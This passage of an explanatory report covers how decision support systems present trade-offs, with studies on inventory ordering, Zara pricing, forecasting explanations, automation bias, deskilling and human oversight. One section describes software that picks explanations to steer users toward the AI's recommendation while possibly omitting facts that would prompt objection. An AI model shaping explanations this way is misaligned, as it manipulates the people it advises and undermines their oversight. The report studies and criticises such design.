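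The students who salted the roads had trouble turning a probability into a decision. In the second version of the game, LeClerc tested two explanations of the advice, and neither improved overall results or trust. Some of the 169 students saw the full calculation, including the 17% threshold at which the recommendation switches. Others read why following the advice would give better results in the long run. Students with advice did make fewer mistakes near the threshold than students with only a temperature.

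These students knew the rule but never saw the chance of frost, so they could not check the advice against it. The third version, with 178 students, combined the advice with the chance of frost. The expected cost was $1,034 a night when the forecast gave a percentage and $1,054 when it gave a number of days, compared with $1,121 for the temperature alone. But *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference summary of the research, reports that adding advice was no better than showing the chance of frost alone. Students still failed to salt on more than half the nights when the chance was just above 17%.

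None of the three versions put the two numbers side by side, as in "20% chance of frost tonight; salting pays above 17%". Showing them together would let people check the advice quickly and disagree with it for a clear reason. A manager who knows that a frost tonight would do only $4,000 of damage could see that the right threshold is 25% and decide not to salt.

A threshold works well for a yes-or-no decision but less well for a quantity. If the cost of a missing unit rises by 50 cents, the clinic's best order changes from 117 to 118. Showing only that threshold makes the recommendation look fragile, even though the extra unit would save almost nothing. It is more useful to show how far the assumed $8 could be off before it mattered. An order of 117 costs at most $5 a week more than the best possible order if a missing unit costs anything from $3.50 to $15.50, so the nurse manager doesn't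 need to argue over whether the figure should be $7 or $9.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

All of these designs add to the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving it out. He compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller described them during a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. He argues that most decision support systems work like Bluster and should work like Prudence, an approach he calls "evaluative AI".

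Miller bases this on how people decide. Experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation interrupts this process by focusing attention on one option, and explaining the recommendation strengthens that focus. Even a contrastive explanation usually compares each alternative only with the system's choice. Under Miller's approach, the nurse manager could compare orders of 110 and 125 without reference to the recommended 117. She would learn that the larger order leaves about 12 more units unused each week and prevents a shortage of about three.

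In Miller's main example, the diagnosis of skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and shows which features of the lesion count for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer. Evidence can point to the correct diagnosis, but the right order quantity also depends on how bad a shortage is compared with waste. Miller says his framework does not help people make such value judgements. Prudence could list the consequences of ordering 125 units but could not tell the manager whether avoiding a shortage is worth the waste.

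Tests of showing people the evidence for and against each hypothesis have produced mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation, or with an explanation but no recommendation. They also relied less on the AI, and ignored it slightly more often when it could have helped. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. People given evidence took longer but did not report a higher mental load, and many looked at the evidence only superficially.

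Miller anticipated that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence as well, and he expected evaluative AI to demand more effort than a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts evaluative AI with the usual "recommend and defend" approach and also warns that decision-makers may prefer something easier. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. On that basis, evaluative AI suits a hospital choosing next year's operating theatre timetable better than a dispatcher assigning couriers all evening.

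The AI's accuracy also affects which approach works better. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI*, had 242 people trade an imaginary portfolio for 60 virtual days. An AI model estimated the chances that the share price would rise, fall or stay about the same. Some people saw explanations only for the most likely outcome, and others saw them for all three. People did better with explanations for only the most likely outcome when the model was right 75% of the time, but did better with all three when it was right only a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. Seeing explanations for every outcome seems to make people less influenced by the forecast.

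Fukuchi and Yamada then built software that predicts how each combination of explanations will affect the user and shows the combination most likely to produce the decision the AI recommends. This may raise profits when the AI is accurate, but it can't serve as disclosure, because the software may leave out the facts that would lead the user to object. It also had problems when the AI was inaccurate, which is when an operator most needs those facts.

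Average accuracy can hide the effect of these designs. Two groups of nurse managers might make the same number of mistakes, with one group mostly running out of stock and the other mostly throwing it away. When a shortage costs $8 a unit and waste costs $2, the first group's mistakes are far more expensive. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used a method that can detect this difference. It assigned 290 people to one of five designs, including no AI, a recommendation, and evidence without a recommendation, and asked them to judge whether a theme was present in some material. It then measured separately how well people could tell the cases apart and how ready they were to answer "yes". Any test of a display for planners should also measure these separately.

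A middle course between Bluster and Prudence is also possible. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation of a problem did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation can provide that starting point if it is shown with the strongest reasons against it.

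### A panel for the clinic's order

Such a panel for the clinic could fit in the space of a postcard. The dates are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part of the panel | What the nurse manager sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Order 117 units. Expected cost of waste and shortages: $56 a week. |
| Main drawback | About 19 units will go to waste in an average week. |
| Range of demand | Twenty dots along a line, each standing for one week in 20. Four lie beyond 117, at 119, 123, 129 and 139. |
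| Alternatives | 110 units: $60 a week, runs out in 6 weeks out of 20. 125 units: $60 a week, runs out in 2 weeks out of 20. |
| Assumptions | Demand records end on 27 November and leave out patients who went without. A missing unit costs $8, a figure last reviewed in March. |
| What would change the order | If average demand has risen or fallen, change the order by the same number of units. If a missing unit costs between $3.50 and $15.50, 117 is within $5 a week of the best order. |

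The dots and the alternatives describe the same risk, so the manager can check one against the other. If she slides a marker from 117 to 125, two of the four dots that were beyond it are now on the safe side. The panel leaves out the critical ratio, the shape of the demand curve and how the solver works. An analyst can find these on a second screen.

If the manager wants a different quantity, the panel prompts her to change either the forecast or the cost of a shortage, then recalculates the order. She can also type in a quantity without giving a reason, because having to justify every override may lead a busy manager to stop overriding.

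In ordinary weeks, most of the panel could stay collapsed to save time. The software could open it when stock has recently run out or the forecast has changed sharply. But it cannot detect a change that is not yet in its records, such as a clinic opening across the road, so the date of the last record should always be visible.

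## Do people decide better when the trade-off is shown?

A panel like the clinic's could lead the nurse manager to follow more of the system's recommendations or to place better orders. Companies usually hope for both, but many studies measure only adherence, the share of recommendations that operators follow.

Suppose 80 of the system's next 100 recommendations are good and 20 are poor, and the manager overrides 20 of them. Assume that overriding a poor recommendation always produces a good order and overriding a good one always produces a poor order. All 100 orders are good if she overrides the 20 poor recommendations, but only 60 are good if she overrides 20 good ones. Her adherence is 80% in both cases. If a display led her to follow every recommendation, 80 orders would be good, so higher adherence would make her results worse in the first case and better in the second.

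*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) measured adoption, trust and willingness to pay for advice. Participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand, a small newsvendor problem. Every group received the same kind of advice with different wording, such as a mention of past sales data or of "90 percent certainty". The advice matched demand exactly for several days, then recommended ten cups on a day when nobody wanted any. People who had seen the more elaborate explanations were less likely to abandon the advice after this failure. This helped them in the game because the advice soon became accurate again, but continuing to follow a system that had really stopped working would lose money. None of the explanations mentioned the cost of an unsold cup or a missed sale.

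### Zara's clearance prices

The fashion chain Zara clears its stock in a 10- to 12-week sale at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the prices. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes how these managers used to track how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale, and cut the price if it would outlast the clearance sale. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

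A higher price can earn more money even if it leaves some stock unsold. If 100 coats would all sell at €40 but only 80 would sell at €60, the higher price brings in €4,800 instead of €4,000 and leaves 20 coats unsold. In 2008, Zara adopted a decision support system that recommended the prices expected to maximise revenue. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara left the final decision to the managers and expected them to follow the system voluntarily because their pay depended on revenue.

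In Zara's winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the system's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers often cut prices that the system had recommended leaving alone. Each extra week that the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point. Workload also affected overrides, although it has no obvious connection with whether the recommendations were good. When a product group had more prices to set, own-store managers overrode the system more often and franchise managers slightly less often.

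The managers already had a what-if tool. They could enter a different price and see the system's revenue forecast for it, but the screen still prominently displayed the stock figures from the old weekly reports.

Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011, it added the measure that the system was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of the stock's value at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own result for the same product group and week of the previous year, and franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store adherence. A manager who sees a score of 62 may not know whether that is good. If she also sees that last year's score was 57, she can tell that the sale is going well even though some coats are still unsold.

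Zara made each change in every country at once, so no managers kept the old screen for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (franchise adherence after − before) − (own-store adherence after − before).

For instance, if franchise adherence rose by 12 points and own-store adherence by 2.5, the estimated effect would be 9.5 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as an unusually easy season. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new screen.

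That assumption is open to doubt. Own-store managers also saw the new figures. The researchers used them as the comparison group because they had helped to improve the screen, whereas the changes came to franchise managers from outside. The estimate therefore measures how much more the franchises responded and leaves out any benefit that both groups shared. Franchise managers also started from a lower level and may have been catching up for other reasons, although the analysis allowed for how long each country had used the system.

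The effect differed greatly between managers. Franchise managers in the lowest quarter for adherence before the second change raised their adherence by 15.3 points, and those in the next quarter raised theirs by 5.5. Adherence hardly changed in the third quarter and fell by 4.7 points in the top quarter. The new figure may have persuaded the most reluctant managers. But some of this pattern would have appeared without it, because people with an unusually low or high result in one period tend to have a more ordinary one in the next.

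Both adherence and the revenue measure were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, since the clothes and the economy also changed in between. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the system's prices earned more on average, but it can't show which overrides the new screen prevented. Managers probably earned more if they stopped cutting prices just to clear stock, but may have earned less if they stopped acting on local knowledge.

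### Explaining how a forecast works

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2021), Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues at the University of Cologne gave people a different kind of information, an account of how an algorithm made its forecasts. They asked 509 online workers to forecast demand for ten products, using ten periods of past data for each. The workers made their own forecasts, saw the algorithm's and then gave final ones. One group learned nothing about the algorithm, another learned that it averaged the past ten periods, and a third read about a neural network. The algorithm's forecasts were the same for all three groups.

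The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − advice).

Someone who starts at 600, sees advice of 500 and finishes at 550 has given the advice a weight of 50%. The results were:

| Measure | No explanation | Simple average, explained | Neural network, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
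| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The group that understood the advice best used it least and made the worst forecasts. Demand in the task varied around a constant level, so a plain average predicted it very well, and the advice alone had an average error of only 66 units. Following the advice more closely therefore meant better decisions in this experiment, but operators can't assume the same at work.

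The 2021 paper reported that explaining the neural network significantly increased the use of its advice, though the improvement in accuracy was not significant. The published version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), added a second experiment that did not replicate the increase in use. In that experiment, participants learned at the start that demand fluctuated around a constant level, and the more complex algorithm was a regression that checked for a trend. Use of the advice was similar in all three groups, so explaining the simple method no longer reduced it and explaining the complex one no longer increased it.

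Lehmann and colleagues conclude that people's use of advice depends on whether they think the method behind it suits the task. People who thought the method too simple gave its advice less weight, while those who thought it too complex used the advice about as much as people who had no explanation. But participants rated the method's complexity after making their final forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring the advice by calling the method too simple.

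People who want an explanation may not use it well. In a class of 450 students, about 94% wanted to know how an algorithm worked. But students who received an explanation of a simple rule for choosing spare parts followed its advice less often than those who did not, even though the advice was optimal. *Keep It Mystic?*, by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, describes an earlier forecasting experiment in which explaining a simple, optimal algorithm improved people's understanding but led them to use its advice less and perform worse.

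A clinic could respond by explaining why a simple method is suitable as well as how it works. A manager who reads only that the forecast is an average of past weeks may think she can easily improve on it. If she also learns that demand has shown no trend, she has less reason to try. But these experiments give little guidance on showing her the trade-off, because participants only had to forecast demand, not weigh overage against shortage.

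### A person, a formula and a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied complete ordering decisions. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played an inventory game based on real fashion sales. A standard formula estimated demand from past data and recommended an order. In two of the three modes, an LLM could change that recommendation based on the product description, the calendar and recent events. Participants played a different game in each mode, with modes randomly matched to games.

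A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, which nobody could expect to achieve. The average scores were:

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The LLM, using the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the LLM's recommendation and written reasons | 0.534 |
| The LLM, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

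People did better than both the formula and the LLM when they made the final decision themselves. Occasional guidance worked less well, although Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse that gap.

The rise from 0.466 to 0.534 may not be due to the written reasons, because people who received them also received a better recommendation. With no person involved, the LLM's orders scored 0.106 higher than the formula's, so people might have gained just as much from seeing the LLM's number alone. Measuring the effect of the reasons would require another group that saw the same number without reasons.

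People sometimes overrode the LLM in response to real problems or foreseeable changes in demand. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as incoming stock and so recommended ordering too little. The LLM sometimes missed this, and people ordered more than it recommended. In a game about blazers, people ordered less than the LLM recommended in the summer and more as autumn approached.

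Average scores can rise with an LLM's help even if nobody beats both their own unaided score and the LLM's, for example if weak players copy the LLM and strong players ignore it. To test for this, Baek and colleagues compared the distribution of scores among people who had the LLM's help with a second distribution, which took the higher of each unaided person's score and the LLM's. If 70% of the second distribution falls below 0.5 but only 40% of the first does, at least 30% of people must have gained from working with the LLM. The estimated minimum was 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games. With only about 21 people per mode in each game, chance could produce a sizeable gap between the distributions, so the two lower figures are weak evidence. The average individual gain was statistically significant in only one game.

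The LLM also responded weakly to the cost of running out of stock, and its reasons might not reveal this. In separate tests on 1,320 inventory problems, the researchers varied the critical ratio, which determines how much stock is worth holding. As the ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods that ended with stock left over should have increased clearly. It rose from 47% to 60% for the formula, but only from 74% to 76% for the LLM acting alone. When the LLM started from the formula's recommendation, the share rose from 67% to 74%. These figures are for Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models may respond better. Still, an operator could read a sensible paragraph about seasonal demand without noticing that the order hardly depended on the cost of running out.

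### Overrides at work

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year. This could mean that the experts were stubborn or that the system was poor.

To judge an override, a company has to estimate what would have happened without it. This is fairly easy for forecasts, because the company can later compare both the original and the adjusted forecast with actual demand. It is harder for prices, because nobody observes what the recommended price would have earned. An experiment can solve this by allowing overrides for some products and blocking them for others.

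Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override the stocking system. On average, the overrides reduced profitability. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, where past data are a poor guide, and reduced it for mature and declining products. A company that looked only at the average might ban all overrides and lose the useful ones.

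Forecasting data show a similar split. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes and colleagues, 2009) examined changes people made to computer forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, and larger ones tended to improve them. A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know about something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones when a number merely looks wrong. Upward adjustments were also less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that optimism played a part.

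The size of an override is not a reliable test everywhere. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite research by Tan and Staats in which departures from a prescribed process helped only when they were small. A company therefore has to check its own records before adopting a rule such as requiring a second opinion on every small change.

Sometimes the best response to overrides is to change the system. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouse workers who packed orders into boxes that an algorithm had chosen. An item that fits a box in theory may be awkward to pack, so workers sometimes took a larger box. A clearer explanation of the recommendation would not have made the items easier to pack. The researchers instead designed an algorithm that predicted these changes and allowed for them when choosing the box, which shortened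 packing times.

### When the operator knows something the system doesn't

Suppose the nurse manager hears that another clinic nearby may close next week, which would raise her average demand from 100 units to 130. The system has no record of this and still recommends 117 units. With the same costs as before, the expected cost of each choice is:

| Order | If the other clinic stays open | If it closes |
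|---|---|---|
| 117 units, as recommended | $56 | $135 |
| 147 units, allowing for the closure | $95 | $56 |

Ordering 147 saves $79 if the other clinic closes and wastes $39 if it doesn't. Of these two orders, 147 is better if she thinks the chance of closure is above 39 / (39 + 79), or about 33%. She can use uncertain information, as long as the system's forecast doesn't already include it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and receives an AI recommendation. Whether the AI helps depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. But people may combine the two sources badly, for example by treating overlapping information as independent. Suppose the system has already raised the clinic's forecast to 100 because of a flu outbreak, and the manager adds 15 units for the same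 outbreak. She will order 132 instead of 117, and the expected cost will rise from $56 to $69.

Another common mistake is to give the algorithm the same weight every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this "naïve advice-weighting". If the nurse manager always averages her own forecast with the system's, she will settle on 115 in the week of the closure, when 130 would be right, and order 132 units at an expected cost of $74 instead of $56. In an ordinary week, when a vague feeling leads her to forecast 90, she will settle on 95 and order 112, which costs about $2 more than the recommended order. Her average adherence would not reveal that she trusts the system too much when she knows something important and too little when she doesn't.

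Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve weighting, in which people average the algorithm's prediction with their own, increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, people learned which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them. This helped them judge when to depart from its predictions, and error fell by 25%. In a third, a further change encouraged people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information that they alone had, instead of averaging the two predictions, and error fell by 34%.

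This need not contradict the Cologne experiments, in which an explanation could make people's forecasts worse, because a list of inputs and a description of a formula have different uses. A manager who knows that the forecast uses past demand and the time of year can see that it does not account for the closure. A description of how the system averages past weeks may prompt her to criticise the method even when she has no information to add. The clinic's panel should therefore name the inputs and any important events that the forecast does not cover.

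The wording of the request also matters. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used. They prove in simplified models that this leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because people make random errors. The nurse manager's own estimate of total demand would include her errors in interpreting the records, which the system has already analysed. Her estimate of just the extra patients from the closure leaves those errors out. The panel could include the question, "How many more or fewer patients do you expect for reasons not listed here?"

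A company can also test whether its operators have useful information that the system lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes looking at cases that are indistinguishable to the algorithm. The clinic could collect all the weeks for which the system had the same inputs and forecast 100 units. If demand was usually higher in the weeks when the manager expected more, she was using information that the system didn't have. If her expectations were unrelated to demand, her overrides in similar weeks probably added only noise. A clinic that orders weekly would need a long time to collect enough cases, so this test suits a retailer with thousands of products better.

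### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

A system could withhold recommendations when they would distract people from what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) developed a framework in which the algorithm sometimes makes no recommendation, and used it to analyse an online hiring experiment. The aim is to choose recommendations by their effect on the final decision, since the most accurate advice may not produce the best decisions. If managers already choose well among familiar products, advice on those products cannot improve their decisions and may make them worse.

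Designers seldom know exactly how people will react to advice, so McLaughlin and Spiess derived rules that perform as well as possible in the worst case consistent with limited data. Noti and Chen took a related approach in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). Their algorithm responds to the user and offers advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this algorithm than when they received advice in every case. Occasionally working without advice might also help operators keep their skills.

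However, selective advice can hide the trade-off. If the clinic's system shows nothing in an unusual week, the manager can't see the balance between waste and shortages, and she may not know whether the system has no useful advice or has broken down. The system could avoid this by still showing the forecast, the unit costs and the consequences of several orders, while leaving out the recommended quantity. This would resemble Miller's proposal to give people evidence without a recommendation, but would apply only when a recommendation is likely to do harm.

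### Human–AI teams compared with either alone

Baek and colleagues contrast their result with much less encouraging research. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, although they usually did better than people without AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations tended to do well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

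This last result covers many kinds of explanation, most of which had nothing to do with trade-offs. A highlighted phrase in a film review and the cost of a late delivery both count as explanations, but only the cost would help someone choose a delivery plan. The experiments also predate the current generation of models. As AI improves, a person has to contribute more for the two together to do better than the AI alone.

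In the inventory game, people working with the LLM scored about 10% more than the better of the LLM alone and people with only the formula. The game gave people several chances to correct mistakes, and they could see some events that the LLM overlooked, such as missing deliveries. People have fewer chances to improve on the LLM's answer in a task where both see the same picture and give one answer.

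A hospital that intends to keep nurse managers in charge of ordering should compare the orders of managers who see only the recommendation with the orders of managers who also see the trade-off. A fair test would give both groups the same recommendations, including some that are wrong for reasons the managers could know. It would measure the cost of waste and shortages, and record separately how often managers overrode good and bad advice.

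## Does opaque optimisation weaken human judgement and oversight?

A hospital keeps a nurse manager in charge of ordering partly so that somebody can catch mistakes in the software's recommendations. This works only if she checks the recommendations, knows enough to judge them and can change the order when she disagrees. Critics of opaque systems worry that she may stop checking (automation bias), lose the skill to check (deskilling) or remain formally responsible for decisions she no longer controls.

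The worry is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong, but people maintain the skills needed to take over by doing the routine work. Operators in early automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. At the clinic, a manager who had placed her own orders for ten years would notice at once if the system recommended 60 units in January, but a successor who had only ever approved recommendations might miss it.

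Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions as it made them. Companies install computers for this work because computers can process more information than a person can, and do it faster. The operator can therefore judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and orders of 105 and 117 units look about equally acceptable.

### Do people stop checking?

Automation bias can mean following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because it gave no warning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how readily people follow wrong advice. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from giving a tool one defined step, such as a sum on a calculator.

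In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs five. About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. The third experiment, with 450 people, added a small bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback for about half of them. The share of correct answers was:

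| Experiment | Without the chatbot | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates its influence, because some of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points. People with the chatbot were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), and those who faced more wrong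 answers were not significantly less confident.

On these figures, the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most planning systems are probably right far more often than that, so a company can have good average results and poor oversight at the same time. People did worst when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a company most needs a person to step in.

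With the bonus and feedback, people rejected 42% of wrong answers instead of 20%, and they followed right answers slightly more often. But when the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 points lower than they did unaided. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so it's unclear which one helped. Few planners learn within seconds whether a decision was right, so the feedback may be hard to reproduce at work.

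The experiments used puzzles rather than professional decisions, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time, which a company would soon notice. But most people could have checked the answers with a pencil. If people skip an easy check, they may be even less likely to attempt one that requires finding a hidden weight.

Operators also need to recognise when they don't know something, so that they can phone a supplier or ask an analyst. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. People with access gave more incorrect answers and reported higher confidence. Paying them for accuracy made them seek advice less and admit ignorance somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

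The form of AI assistance may also affect human judgement. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes Spatola's experiments, in which people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that gave them instructions, direct answers or both. Direct answers led to more reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. Systems that give direct answers can look better at first because they save time, so a company that measured only early results would probably choose them.

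### Do people lose the skill to check?

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible growths on the video as a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

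Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience. They seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have searched less actively because they had become used to the software's prompts. An earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when watching colonoscopy videos with such software. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop, which they saw in several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior".

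Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is more cautious. The study was observational, and it isn't clear whether chance alone decided which patients had an examination without AI after the software arrived. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. A larger share of patients were men after the software arrived, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. Other differences between the patients could still explain part of the drop. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

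A later Norwegian trial produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

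| Study | Doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors became less likely to find a growth. In Norway, neither group changed significantly. The software raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate to 39.5% while they had it, but it did not help the experienced ones.

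The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and end once doctors stop using the software. A temporary loss would matter less in a hospital that had given up its software than in one where the software failed suddenly during regular use. General experience gained over the trial could have hidden a small loss of skill among the Norwegian doctors, some of whom did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

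Some AI assistance may build skill. In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps doctors judge what type of growth they are looking at. They reasoned that doctors could learn from the immediate feedback it gives on their judgement.

Office work is a closer parallel to planning. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm that had relied for years on software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of items such as buildings and machines. As the accountants came to depend on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully, all of which made them more dependent. Neither staff nor managers noticed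 the loss of skill until the firm stopped using the software. Because the study covers only one firm, it can explain how skill erodes but not how often this happens.

Control over when help appears may also affect how much people learn. Knowledge at Wharton describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who received help only when the system provided it improved by 64%. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students with free access knew they were relying on the tutor too much but used it more and more. Warning planners about overreliance may therefore do little to reduce it.

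None of these studies tested whether showing the trade-off preserves skill, and no published experiment seems to have done so. To test this, researchers could first measure how well planners order without help, then randomly give some a bare recommendation and others the same recommendation with its costs, risks and alternatives. After several months, both groups would place some orders without the system. Disclosure would have helped if the group that saw the trade-off had lost less skill. The experiment would need many decisions. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to pick up a change in detection from 30% to 35%, though a large retailer could collect that many orders in days.

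### Responsibility without control

Even a skilled and attentive operator may have little power over the result. A dispatcher who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each. If something goes wrong, the log will still show that the dispatcher approved the plan.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, which were real, but automation had left the crew with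 little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applies a similar argument to public policy. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can also do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a poor algorithm and harder to hold anyone responsible for it. Green would require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the system.

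Some overrides are valuable, so his argument doesn't imply that agencies should remove people. But agencies that rely on human review should test it. Spatola recommends checking whether people can detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether they can realistically use their right to override. A company could do this by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and counting how many operators catch it, with a safeguard to stop the bad plan from going ahead.

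### The strike on Minab

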